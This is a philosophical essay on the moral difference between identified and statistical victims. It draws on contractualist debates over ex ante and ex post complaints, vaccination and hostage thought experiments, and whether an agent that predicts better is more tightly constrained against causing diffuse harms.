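# Statistical and identified victims when an agent can predict who will be harmed

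## Identified victims, statistical victims and prohibitions on harm

An identified victim is a particular person who the agent knows will come to harm. A statistical victim is a person who will come to harm, or can be expected to, but whom the agent can't identify. A firefighter who knows that Alice is on the second floor of a burning house faces an identified victim. A city council that dims the street lights to save money, and can expect an extra pedestrian or two to die over the next year, faces statistical victims. Those who die will be particular people, but nobody on the council can identify them beforehand.

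Most people respond very differently to identified and statistical victims. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) describes a greater inclination to help people whom one can identify as being at high risk of great harm, and to avoid harming them. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. Whether people ought to have this inclination is a separate question, which interests philosophers partly because prohibitions on harm seem to follow the same pattern. The rule against killing a particular person is about as firm as any in morality, but nobody keeps a rule against doing anything from which someone, somewhere, might die.

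### Where the distinction comes from

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the distinction its modern form in a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He thought people would swamp the post office with small change to save a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas. But if they heard that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts would deteriorate and cause a "barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths", he thought few would cry or reach for their chequebooks. People would give to the girl even though she would gain some months at most and the decline of the hospitals might well take more life than that.

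Schelling wanted to work out how a government should value measures that save lives. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf 2013) traces that problem to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. Around 1950, RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers for a first strike on the Soviet Union. They gave the lives of the aircrews no weight because they saw no way to put a number on them, and so they recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. The Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. Schelling got around the difficulty by asking what people would give up for a small reduction in their own risk, rather than what a life is worth.

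Banzhaf gives the example of a city of one million people where cleaner air reduces each resident's risk of premature death by 1 in 500,000. Across the whole city, the policy can be expected to save two lives. But each resident's risk falls by only 0.0002 percentage points, which is hardly worth noticing. Both descriptions are correct, and much of the later dispute is about which one a moral agent should go by.

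The philosopher Norman Daniels later supplied the definitions that much of the ethical debate starts from. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (Daniels 2012) describes an identified victim as someone like Terry Q., who lies injured in the passenger seat of a wrecked car on a particular street corner, or Jessica McClure, the child who fell into a Texas well in 1987 and whose family received $700,000 in donations. A statistical victim is the person who, according to traffic records, will be in a similar crash tomorrow, or one of the children who will fall into wells next year if nobody caps the wells better.

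Daniels adds that the rescuer need not know the victim's name, and that a very minimal form of identification will do. That seems right, since people help injured strangers without knowing their names, and Schelling describes the girl in his example only by her age and hair colour. But Daniels's condition leaves open how little identification is enough, because "the first patient to arrive tomorrow" also picks out exactly one person. Daniels also notes that tomorrow's crash victim may be identified once the crash has happened, so the same person can be a statistical victim before the crash and an identified one after it.

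Daniels at first thought the preference for identified victims could have no normative force, but the arguments on both sides persuaded him that reasonable people can disagree about it.

### Constraints and diffuse risks

Schelling's and Daniels's examples are about rescue, and prohibitions on harm are stricter than duties to rescue. Philosophers call a moral prohibition on harming someone a "constraint" if it holds even when breaking it would do more good overall. The standard example is a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think the surgeon must not do it.

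A diffuse risk is a small probability of serious harm spread over many people. Suppose, reversing Banzhaf's example, that a factory's fumes add 1 in 500,000 to each of a million residents' risk of death. The owner can expect to kill two people. Has the owner broken the constraint against killing?

A workable constraint against killing has to deal with probabilities between zero and one, and the surgeon's case doesn't show how. If any probability of killing someone breaks the constraint, it rules out most of modern life. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) mentions aviation and bridge building among the useful activities that an over-strict view threatens to forbid. If the constraint rules out only acts that are certain to cause harm, it forbids almost nothing. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried's example of someone who aims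 a gun at another person's head and pulls the trigger. This person is overwhelmingly likely to kill, but not certain to, since the gun could misfire or be unloaded.

### Two ways of counting a complaint

The most developed attempt to say how comes from contractualism, the moral theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only because of what it does to them personally, and they may not add their objections to other people's. Rüger illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Contractualists save Ann, because her objection to being left to die is stronger than any one person's objection to a headache. According to Suikkanen, Scanlon was motivated by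 the conviction that morality should protect individuals from being sacrificed for the general good. Constraints express much the same conviction, so the contractualist debate about risk bears on them.

A complaint is the objection that one person can raise against an act or policy because of what it does to that person. Contractualists disagree about how large a complaint is when the outcome is uncertain.

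An ex ante complaint is discounted by how unlikely the harm to the person complaining is when the agent chooses. In Suikkanen's account, each person multiplies the possible burdens by their likelihoods and adds up the results. An ex post complaint counts at the full size of the harm that someone will foreseeably suffer. For this kind of complaint, people consider the distribution of outcomes that the policy will foreseeably produce, and whoever ends up worst off objects to what has happened to them. Zameska's *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (2025) illustrates the difference with someone who points a revolver holding one round in its six chambers at a person and pulls the trigger once. The target's ex ante complaint is "I face a one-sixth chance of death", and the ex post complaint is "I will die".

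In the factory case, each resident's ex ante complaint is one five-hundred-thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death, so a modest benefit to the residents would outweigh it. The strongest ex post complaint is far stronger, because it is that of a person whom the fumes have killed.

If the risks to the residents are independent, there is about a 13.5 per cent chance that nobody dies. Ex post contractualists disagree about how to handle this. Zameska takes the ex post view to count the full harm whatever its probability, whereas Rüger, who also defends an ex post view, thinks that its most plausible form takes account of how likely the deaths are. The disagreement matters less as the expected number of deaths grows, because it becomes practically certain that someone will die.

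Scanlon at first took the ex post view. He later changed his position, crediting an early version of Johann Frick's paper *Contractualism and social risk* (2015).

### Mass Vaccination

Frick's central example is a case called Mass Vaccination. A virus threatens one million young children and will kill all of them if nobody acts. The agent can produce only one vaccine, and every child will receive it. Frick presents two separate choices, in each of which Vaccine 1 has a different rival. Rüger puts all three vaccines side by side:

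- Vaccine 1 is certain to save every child, but the virus will permanently paralyse one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving completely unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the vaccine does nothing and the child dies. The outcomes for different children are independent. Frick calls the children who end up dying the luckless children.
- Vaccine 3 is certain to leave 999,000 children completely unharmed. Because of a known feature of their genes it is certain to fail for the other 1,000, and the agent knows who they are. These are the doomed children.

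Vaccine 2 is expected to kill 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 children, and Vaccine 3 kills exactly 1,000. The only numerical difference is that the toll under Vaccine 2 can vary, falling between about 940 and 1,060 some 95 per cent of the time. It is hard to see how that variation could matter morally.

Rüger offers a rough scale on which life in full health counts as 10, life with one paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0. The exact figures are arbitrary, but they let us calculate each child's complaint as a shortfall from full health. Under Vaccine 1 every child has a complaint of 2, both ex ante and ex post, because the paralysis is certain. Under Vaccine 2 each child's ex ante complaint is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, while the ex post complaint of a child who dies is 10. Under Vaccine 3 each child who will die has a complaint of 10, both ex ante and ex post, because that child's chance of death is already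 1.

| | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected total loss | 2,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Strongest ex ante complaint | 2 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Strongest ex post complaint | 2 | 10 | 10 |

(Strictly, a doomed child who objects that the agent should have chosen Vaccine 1 has lost a life with one paralysed leg, and not a life in full health, so the complaint should be 8. Rüger thinks that Frick overlooks this. It does not change the order.)

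Contractualists choose the option whose strongest complaint is smallest. Those who assess complaints ex ante rank Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last. Those who assess them ex post rank Vaccine 1 first, with Vaccines 2 and 3 probably tied. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's gains and losses, prefers either of the lethal vaccines to Vaccine 1 by a factor of 200 and is indifferent between the two. So only the ex ante contractualist ranks Vaccine 2 above Vaccine 3.

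Many people do intuitively distinguish Vaccine 2 from Vaccine 3. Vaccine 2 resembles an ordinary immunisation programme, and Suikkanen points out that people accept such programmes even when they carry a known chance of fatal side effects for some children. Choosing Vaccine 3 means looking at a list of 1,000 children and letting them die so that the rest can keep the use of both legs.

In Mass Vaccination, the virus does the damage under all three options, so the case is primarily about whom to save. If the virus were instead harmless to the 1,000 children on the list and Vaccine 3 would poison them, giving it to them would be about as clear a breach of a constraint against killing as one could construct. By contrast, a vaccine that protects everyone from the virus but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing any given child still looks like a public health measure, though a dangerous one. The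 inclination to treat identified and statistical victims differently is, if anything, stronger when the agent does the harm than when the virus does.

### "Someone will die" and "someone whom we know will die"

Frick explains the difference by what we know in each case. As Rüger reports the contrast, with Vaccine 2 "we know that someone will die", whereas with Vaccine 3 "there is someone whom we know will die". Frick objects that ex post contractualists treat the second situation as if it were only the first.

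The two phrases differ in what falls inside the agent's knowledge. Write K for "the agent knows that" and D(x) for "x will die". Then the contrast is between

K ∃x D(x): the agent knows that there is some child who will die;

∃x K D(x): there is some child of whom the agent knows that he or she will die.

Anyone who knows that Alice will die can work out that someone will die, but a person can know that someone will die without knowing who. In a raffle where the organisers must draw a winner, for example, everybody knows that some ticket will win, but nobody knows which one.

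With Vaccine 2, the agent can be almost certain that at least one child will die. Each of the million children has a 0.999 chance of surviving, so the chance that they all survive is less than 1 in 10^434. For an ex post contractualist, knowing that someone will die is enough to raise a full-sized complaint against Vaccine 2. The ex ante view requires a particular child to whom the agent could attach that complaint, and no child qualifies because each has only a 0.001 chance of dying. Rüger doubts that the distinction between knowing that someone will die and knowing who will die has the moral importance Frick gives it.

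Frick stipulates that his probabilities are epistemic. An epistemic probability is how likely something is given a body of evidence, whereas an objective chance is a feature of the world and would remain even if everything about the past and present were known. So the 1 in 1,000 under Vaccine 2 describes the agent's evidence about each child. The case as described leaves open that something in the children's blood already determines for whom the vaccine will fail, and that nobody has found out how to read it. The doomed children under Vaccine 3 differ in that their genetic peculiarity is *known*.

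Economists have encountered a milder version of this problem. *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2007) starts from the fact that conventional evaluations treat risks as small and similar across a population, although some people face much higher risks than others and the differences are imperfectly known. If social welfare is defined as the sum of everyone's expected utility, better information about who those people are does not affect it. The information does affect the economic valuation of the same change in risk, which adds up the money that would compensate each individual. As in the table above, who bears the risk affects a measure built from individual prospects but not a total.

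That effect comes from partial information, such as a medical test or an actuary might supply. Frick's agent has almost no such information and can tell the children apart only under Vaccine 3. Suppose instead that the agent could forecast every outcome and knew, before the first injection, whether Vaccine 2 would work for each of the million children. What difference would remain between knowing that someone will die and knowing of a particular person that they will die?

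## The argument that better prediction turns statistical victims into identified ones

An agent who could forecast every outcome would never face merely statistical victims, because whenever the agent knew that someone would die, it would also know who. The children who would die under Vaccine 2 would be identified in advance, as those who would die under Vaccine 3 already are. The strongest ex ante complaint against Vaccine 2 would rise from 0.01 to 10 on Rüger's scale. An ex ante contractualist would then rank Vaccine 2 below Vaccine 1, even though the vaccine, the virus and the children had not changed.

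The reasoning seems to apply to much more than vaccines. If ignorance makes a victim statistical, then an agent who predicts better has fewer statistical victims and more identified ones, and so is permitted to do less. Whether that follows depends on what "statistical" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

### What makes a victim statistical

Calling a victim statistical most often means that the agent does not know who the victim is. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) discusses a case of this kind, the philosopher Michael Otsuka's Dust. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States, and the government has two ways of containing it. The first would cause Bob Johnson, a resident of Boca Raton, Florida, to lose a leg. The second would release a dust cloud over California that kills exactly one of the state's forty million residents,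 someone with a genetic predisposition to react to it. Nobody knows who has the predisposition. But someone already has it, and a government that could test everyone in time would know who that person was. Better prediction removes this kind of anonymity altogether.

A victim can also be statistical because nothing has yet settled who it will be. In another of Steuwer's cases a gigantic, truly indeterministic roulette wheel spins over California and drops a ball on one resident. No evidence that anyone could gather beforehand would point to the victim, so even a perfect forecaster would be as ignorant as everyone else. (Rüger doubts that objective chances of this kind exist at all.)

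When people call victims statistical, they sometimes mean that the risk is thinly spread, so that no individual is in much danger. This is easily confused with not knowing who the victim is, but either can occur without the other. A doctor who gives Alice a drug with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing her exposes a known person to a small risk. If a kidnapper is going to shoot one of three hostages, the families don't know which, but each hostage's risk is large. Prediction removes the thin spread to the extent that it comes from ignorance. In Dust, each Californian seems to face a 1 in 40 million risk, but in fact one of them is certain to die and the others are safe. Steuwer sees little point in spreading risks of that sort once it is settled who will die. With the roulette wheel, the chances themselves are small and stay small whatever the agent learns.

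Lastly, a victim may be statistical in the sense that we can't picture them vividly. Schelling's readers can picture a girl with brown hair but not a rise in preventable deaths. A forecast can identify a victim without making them vivid. If the test in Dust returned a nine-digit record number, the government would know exactly whom it was about to kill, but the public would probably feel very little. Steuwer doesn't think vividness should matter. He imagines the president justifying the dust cloud to its victim, once by addressing "Charlotte Williams, born on the first of June 1975" and once by addressing "the Californian with the genetic predisposition". He considers the two justifications equally good, because a name, a birthday or a person's tastes add nothing of moral importance. If people protect statistical victims less only because they are hard to picture, that looks like a bias,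 and better forecasts wouldn't remove it.

So the argument concerns victims like the one in Dust, whom someone with better information could pick out before the act.

### The argument

1. A constraint forbids an act that the agent knows will seriously harm a particular person.
2. A victim is statistical only because the agent does not know who it is.
3. A good enough predictor knows who it is.
4. So the predictor's diffuse risks fall under the constraint, though the same act by a human does not.

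The first premise describes the clearest cases of a constraint, such as the surgeon's. It doesn't require the prohibition to be absolute. A constraint can allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe and still hold whenever breaking it would do only somewhat more good.

The second premise is the knowledge-relative view, and the word "only" makes it a strong claim. In the roulette wheel case, the victim is statistical for everyone, however much they know. The argument therefore covers at most the harms where the state of the world already determines who the victims will be, though that may still be most harms.

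The third premise is partly a matter of definition, since a predictor that didn't know who would be harmed wouldn't count as good enough. But that standard is demanding, because many forecasters are good at predicting totals and not individual cases. Insurers, for example, can predict how many of their customers will die next year but have very little idea which ones. It is also unclear how sure an agent must be that someone will die to count as knowing it.

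The argument also concludes that the human may go ahead, but its premises show only that the predictor may not. Premise 1 identifies one kind of act that a constraint forbids, and leaves open whether a constraint forbids other kinds. To let the human go ahead, we have to add that a constraint forbids an act *only if* the agent knows that it will seriously harm a particular person. Most people seem to assume something like this, or they would not accept aviation and bridge building. But an ex post contractualist has no reason to accept it.

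### Ten deaths among a million people

Suppose a factory uses a solvent whose vapour will kill exactly ten of the million people who live nearby. Whether the vapour kills someone depends on their genes, so the ten already differ from their neighbours, although nobody can tell who they are. Given what the owner knows, each resident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying.

Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, would count the solvent's victims as predictable statistical lives, because the owner can say how many people will die. They argue that society usually does more to protect such lives than to protect the same number of lives at stake in an improbable disaster. So we'd expect people to be relatively careful already in a statistical case like the solvent.

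The factory now obtains two forecasts. The first shows that all ten victims are among the 1,000 residents who carry a particular genetic marker. Each carrier therefore has a 1 per cent chance of dying, and the other 999,000 residents are safe. The second forecast names the ten. The complaints in the table use the scale from Mass Vaccination, on which death is a loss of 10.

| | Before any forecast | After the first forecast | After the second forecast |
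|---|---|---|---|
| People who might die | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Highest individual probability | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Strongest ex ante complaint | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Strongest ex post complaint | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose the solvent is an ingredient in a cheap medicine, and that every resident would lose 0.05 on the same scale if the factory stopped using it.

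A utilitarian keeps the factory running whatever the forecasts are, because the residents as a group gain 50,000 and lose 100. An ex post contractualist closes it at every stage, because a complaint of 10 is much stronger than a complaint of 0.05. An ex ante contractualist keeps it open at first, because the strongest complaint against the solvent is 0.0001, which is trivial compared with 0.05, but closes it after the first forecast, when that complaint rises to 0.1.

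That is earlier than the numbered argument would close it. The first forecast doesn't let the owner know that any particular person will die, because each carrier of the marker has a 99 per cent chance of surviving. If we take the word "knows" in the first premise at face value, the constraint applies only once the owner has the ten names. A complaint that grows with probability and a prohibition that begins only with knowledge agree when nobody can tell the residents apart and when the owner can name the victims, but they disagree in between, where most real forecasts fall.

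### Why learning tends to raise the highest individual risk

The rise from 0.00001 to 1 is an instance of the general result that, on average, new information cannot lower the highest individual probability.

The proof is short. Let p(i) be the probability, before the forecast, that person i will die. The forecast may come out in various ways. Let q(s) be the probability that it comes out as s, and let p(i | s) be person i's probability of dying if it does. For anyone who reasons consistently, today's probability is the average of the probabilities that they might have after the forecast:

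p(i) = Σ q(s) × p(i | s)

Now let M(s) be the highest probability that anybody has after outcome s. By definition M(s) is at least as large as p(i | s), whoever person i is. Taking the average over all the outcomes gives

Σ q(s) × M(s) ≥ Σ q(s) × p(i | s) = p(i)

This holds for every person, including the one who initially had the highest probability, so the new maximum is on average at least as large as the old one.

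In mathematical terms, the maximum is a convex function, meaning that its value at an average of several points is never greater than the average of its values at those points. Expected deaths, by contrast, are the sum of everyone's probabilities, which on average stays the same when information arrives.

Computer scientists who study how systems leak secrets use the same fact. One measure in Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, is the highest probability that an attacker assigns to any value of a secret, which is also the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. This probability can't fall when averaged over everything the system might reveal. According to *Information Leakage Games* (2017), a measure of this type is sure never to fall on average if and only if it is convex.

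This holds only on average, because a single piece of news can lower the highest probability. Suppose exactly one of three workers will die, and take the probabilities from Soares and colleagues' example with three possible values, so that Ann's is 7/8 and Bob's and Carl's are 1/16 each. If a test shows that Ann is safe, Bob's and Carl's probabilities rise to 1/2 each, and the highest probability falls from 7/8 to 1/2. But that result has only a 1/8 chance. The other 7/8 of the time, the test shows that Ann is the victim, and the highest probability rises to 1. The average after the test is 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 1/2 = 15/16, which is more than 7/8.

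There are also cases where better prediction doesn't change the average highest probability of death. Steuwer describes a gas that will almost certainly be harmless but has a 1 in 40 million chance of turning toxic and killing all forty million Californians. He makes the chemistry indeterministic, but suppose instead that something in the air already determined the outcome. A perfect forecast would then have a 1 in 40 million chance of putting everyone's probability of death at 1, and would otherwise put it at 0. The average highest probability would remain 1 in 40 million because all Californians share the same fate. Information raises the maximum on average only if it might change who is in the most danger, and there is plenty of such information about ordinary diffuse risks, where a few people die and most don't.

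### A cap on individual risk

Safety rules often limit the risk that any one person may bear. Suppose the factory follows a rule against raising anyone's chance of death above 1 in 10,000. Before the forecasts, the highest individual risk from the solvent is a tenth of the limit. After the first forecast, it is a hundred times the limit. The owner must now shut down because of this new information, although the rule and the solvent have not changed and the owner still expects ten people to die.

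Under a cap of this sort, an act that starts out over the limit may become permissible if the agent learns that the person who seemed to be in danger is safe. But an act that spreads a small risk over many people starts out under the limit, so learning more can only leave it permitted or make it impermissible.

With perfect prediction, it no longer matters where the limit is, because everyone's probability is either 0 or 1. A cap of 1 in 10 and a cap of 1 in a million both ban any act that will kill somebody. Suppose again that the facts already determine who will die in the earlier factory example, with its independent risks of 1 in 500,000. A perfect forecast will show at least one victim about 86.5 per cent of the time, and otherwise the owner can go ahead. The highest individual probability, averaged over the possible forecasts, rises from 0.000002 to 0.865, the chance that someone dies.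 So a perfect predictor who assesses complaints ex ante considers the same complaints as someone who assesses them ex post.

### Three possible conclusions

Before the contractualist debate, Broome (1978) raised this puzzle in *Trying to Value a Life* against economists who priced deaths by asking people how much money they would accept for a small extra risk. Suppose each resident would accept $50 for the solvent's 1 in 100,000 risk of death. The cost of the ten deaths is then $50 million. Once the second forecast identifies the ten, no sum will compensate them, because money is no use to the dead, so the cost becomes infinite.

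Broome's example is a proposal to close the only treatment centre for a rare disease that is fatal without treatment, while some patients' test results are still pending. By the economists' method, the government can approve the closure today but would have to reject it tomorrow, when the results arrive. It can also approve the closure if a computer has put the names in a sealed box that nobody opens, or even if officials know the names but haven't told the patients. Broome thought such a government would be tricking people by exploiting their ignorance.

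One conclusion is that unknown victims deserved full protection all along. Broome thought the value of a death did not depend on whether anyone knows who will die. His comparison shows how strange the alternative is, since it counts a project that kills one known person as worse than a project that kills a thousand unknown people. If a chance of 1 in ten million is too small for anybody to want compensation, a country of fifty million could kill five people at random and record the cost as zero.

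Rüger's vaccine case supports the same conclusion. Doctors have tested a million children and found exactly 1,000 for whom a vaccine won't work, but a computer failure prevents them from matching the results to the children. A second vaccine won't work for a different thousand, who are also unidentified. The doctors choose the first vaccine, and then someone recovers the names of the children it won't work for. Rüger thinks the doctors clearly shouldn't switch to the second vaccine, since this would arbitrarily favour the children whose names were recovered over those whose names are still missing.

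Those who draw this conclusion reject the assumption that a constraint forbids an act only if the agent knows of a particular victim. The human owner and the predictor are then equally bound, and prediction makes no difference. The drawback is that running the factory without knowing who will die would be as bad as running it knowing the ten victims' names, and much of what governments and companies do with a clear conscience would count as killing.

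One could instead conclude that identified victims never deserved extra consideration. The predictor may then do whatever the human may do, even if it knows who will be harmed. Utilitarians already hold this view, and it has some appeal outside utilitarianism. Broome insisted that even a death whose victim we know in advance shouldn't automatically veto a project. He imagined a project that would spare millions of people great suffering but was bound to kill someone, and he thought it couldn't be right for that one death to outweigh everything else. This is consistent with his claim that known and unknown deaths are equally bad, because that claim leaves open how much benefit could outweigh them.

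Anyone who accepts this conclusion rejects the first premise, and it is hard to do that without also giving up the patient's protection against the surgeon. One could reply that the surgeon needs the patient's body, whereas the factory owner would be glad if all ten residents survived. But on that account, the patient is protected because the surgeon would be using their body, not because they are identified.

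The remaining option is to accept the whole argument, including the unstated assumption, and say that protection varies with what the agent knows. Some ordinary judgments fit this view. Serving peanuts to a guest with an allergy is an accident if the host doesn't know about the allergy and dreadful if the host does, even though the guest gets equally ill. Frick's position is close to this. Rüger reports that Frick considers a vaccine case in which only a very expensive test could identify the doomed children. Frick thinks the agent may go ahead without the test, because there are justifiable limits on what we can expect anyone to spend on learning more about each child. Those limits would give a good predictor little excuse for not finding out, since it could do so at almost no expense.

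If protection varies with knowledge, better prediction can reverse obligations as well as add to them. In another of Frick's cases, a miner called Jones is trapped underground, and the money for his rescue could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent for each of 100 future miners. That would save two lives on average, but no future miner has a claim nearly as strong as Jones's, so the ex ante contractualist rescues Jones. If a predictor facing the same choice knows that the safety work would save exactly two people, and knows which two, each of them has a claim as strong as Jones's. If numbers break ties, as Scanlon held, the predictor should save the two and leave Jones to die.

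Suikkanen faults ex ante views for giving moral weight to irrelevant information about personal identity, and this example shows why someone might agree. A defender of varying protection has to say that two factories could release the same solvent and kill the same ten people, and that only the better-informed owner would have broken the constraint. This requires the other owner's ignorance to make a moral difference to what happened to the ten, not just to how much we blame the owner.

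## Whether it matters that nobody knows who the victim is

Ex post contractualists deny that the owner's ignorance makes such a difference. Suikkanen presents their case through the Unexploded Mine, an example by the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. After a war, 100 labourers are about to till a field that contains a mine. They will work far enough apart that it is certain to injure exactly one of them. A villager has a device for finding and removing mines safely, and nobody else knows how to use it. The villager is weak and will catch pneumonia by going out in the bad weather. The mine would harm the labourer ten times as much as the pneumonia would harm the villager.

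Suppose the pneumonia is a loss of 1 and the injury a loss of 10. The villager's complaint against having to go out is 1, because the pneumonia is certain. Each labourer has a 1 in 100 chance of the injury and so an ex ante complaint of 0.1. An ex ante contractualist therefore lets the villager stay in bed. With only nine labourers in the field, each would have a complaint of about 1.1, and the villager would have to go. Bringing in 91 more people would remove the villager's duty to go, although someone would still suffer the same injury if the villager stayed in bed.

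Suikkanen finds that result counterintuitive. Moreau argues that when the agent knows someone will be hurt, that person's objection counts in full, because not knowing who it is gives us no reason to discount it. She limits her argument to such cases. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, finds this limit implausible, since it shouldn't matter so much whether a death is certain or just extremely likely.

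If the villager knew which labourer would step on the mine, that labourer's complaint would be 10 on either way of counting. Both sides would then agree that the villager has to clear the mine or tell that labourer to stay at home.

### Hostages in glass boxes

The vaccine with the lost test results raises the same problem. The doctors don't know which 1,000 children it will fail, so each child's expected welfare is 9.99, the same as under Vaccine 2, compared with 8 under Vaccine 1. An ex ante contractualist must therefore prefer this vaccine to Vaccine 1, but Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3, even though Vaccine 3 differs from this vaccine only in that the doctors have the names. Once someone recovers the names, the strongest complaint against the vaccine is 10 and the strongest against its rival is still 0.01, so the doctors would have to switch. Rüger calls such a switch an unnecessary "second lottery".

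His Glass Box cases are simpler. A villain has put 26 hostages, from Ann to Zeta, in separate glass boxes. Zeta is visible in the last box, which is made of ordinary glass, and the other 25 boxes are made of extra-heavy glass. An agent must choose whether the villain fires one shot at Zeta's box, which will kill her, or one shot at each of the other boxes. The heavy glass will stop the bullets but crack, and the debris will permanently disfigure the 25 people inside, leaving them at 9.5 on the scale from Mass Vaccination. If the agent refuses to choose, the villain will kill everyone.

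A contractualist saves Zeta, because her complaint is 10 and nobody else's is more than 0.5. Now suppose that the boxes are opaque, and that neither the agent nor the hostages know who is in the ordinary one. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there, so the expected welfare of each is:

- with one shot at the ordinary box, 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62
- with 25 shots at the heavy boxes, 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52

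An ex ante contractualist must now let the villain kill the person in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why it should matter whether the glass is transparent. He also objects that the result depends on how many hostages there are, even though their number has no effect on how badly any of them suffers. With 20 people in the heavy boxes the two options tie, and with 19 the ex ante contractualist saves the person in the ordinary box. Frick welcomes this dependence on numbers and calls it "counting the numbers without aggregating".

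The ex ante verdict has some support, because all 26 hostages would want the single shot if asked. Each would accept a small extra chance of death to avoid near-certain disfigurement. Rüger grants this but still thinks that contractualists should be uneasy about killing one person to spare others a fairly minor harm. He adds that the case fits Frick's own description of the worse kind of choice, because there is someone the agent knows will die, namely the person in the ordinary box.

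The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Tom Sinclair suggested to Rüger that an ex ante contractualist could answer the objection by denying that each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance. Somebody is already in the ordinary box, so the single shot isn't in everyone's interest. Rüger replies that Frick can't use this answer, because in the lost-records case there is also already a fact about which children the vaccine will fail. If that fact settles what the children's interests are, the case no longer differs from Vaccine 3.

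### Choosing as one would with full information

A contractualist agent who could see through the opaque glass would save whoever was in the ordinary box. The agent knows this without looking, because the informed choice is the same in all 26 possibilities. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue more generally that an agent who knows what they would choose with full information should choose it now.

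They argue against the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires an agent to choose an option if it gives every person a higher expected utility than any alternative does. They consider choices between giving everyone a slightly better prospect and giving those who end up worst off a much better outcome. Their example is a 2009 decision about mammograms by the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that issues advice on screening.

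The full-information principle is easy to overstate. Suppose a driver knows that one of two bridges will collapse but not which, and can avoid both by taking a long detour. With full information she would take the safe bridge instead of the detour. But she doesn't know which bridge is safe, so the principle doesn't require her to skip the detour and risk crossing one.

It also has to require knowledge, not just a high probability. A fully informed driver would skip the seat belt on almost every trip. In a larger example from Francis, an agent can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will die. A fully informed agent would save the Texans 9,999 times out of 10,000. But removing the risk to the New Yorkers saves 800 lives on average, and Francis thinks it is the right choice. An agent who treated a 99.99 per cent probability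 as knowledge would wrongly save the Texans.

Under Vaccine 2 it is practically certain that some child will die, so if anyone can know anything about the future, the agent knows that full information would reveal a victim. In the factory with independent risks, there may be no victim. An ex post contractualist with full information would close the factory if there were going to be a victim and keep it open if not. The owner doesn't know whether there will be one, so the owner cannot use the principle to decide.

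A perfect predictor is the fully informed chooser that the principle asks us to imagine. If the principle is correct, a human who knows that there will be a victim should do what the predictor would do. The predictor's extra knowledge would then matter only in cases like the factory, where the human doesn't know whether there will be a victim. The last step of the numbered argument, which permits the human but not the predictor to go ahead, would be wrong about the human. People who reject the principle have to defend an agent who goes ahead while certain that a better-informed adviser with exactly the same values would tell them not to.

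### One child at a time

Frick defends such an agent by starting with a single child, Clara, who must have one of the two vaccines. On Rüger's scale, Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to her and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99. An agent who cares only about Clara gives her Vaccine 2, and would do so even if a paralysed leg lowered her place on the scale by only 0.1.

Each of the million children in Mass Vaccination faces Clara's odds, so the same reasoning applies to all of them. Whatever happens, the agent can tell each child afterwards, "When we had to choose, we did what was in your own best interest." An agent who chose Vaccine 1 couldn't say that to any of them. Rüger finds the argument "very seductive" but rejects it.

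Clara will probably be fine, whereas some of the million children are certain to die. Frick denies that this certainty strengthens anyone's complaint. If Clara is the only patient and the vaccine fails, he thinks she has no complaint. A child who dies among the million ran the same risk for the same benefit. In Suikkanen's account, Frick finds it odd that this child should have a stronger complaint merely because someone else would have died if she hadn't. Strengthening it for that reason would combine the complaints of different children across different possible worlds, and contractualists aren't supposed to combine complaints.

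Frick's description isn't quite right, because the children's outcomes are independent. Had one of the children who died survived, no other child would have died in her place. An ex post contractualist can also reject his starting point and say that Clara does have a full complaint if the vaccine fails. On this account, the act is wrong because somebody dies as a result of it, and the agent's evidence bears only on whether the decision was sensible. An agent with one patient can sensibly expect the act to turn out well, but an agent with a million knows in advance that somebody will die. The drawback of this reply is that someone who gives Clara the better vaccine and is unlucky has done the wrong thing, though for good reasons.

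Whoever is right about the human, Frick's argument doesn't help a perfect predictor. The predictor can't tell a child who is harmed that it acted in her best interest, because it knew at the time that it was not doing so. Suikkanen mentions the worry that an ex ante view fails to give people proper concern if it puts the agent behind an artificial veil of ignorance. A human really doesn't know which children will be harmed, but a predictor would have to pretend not to know.

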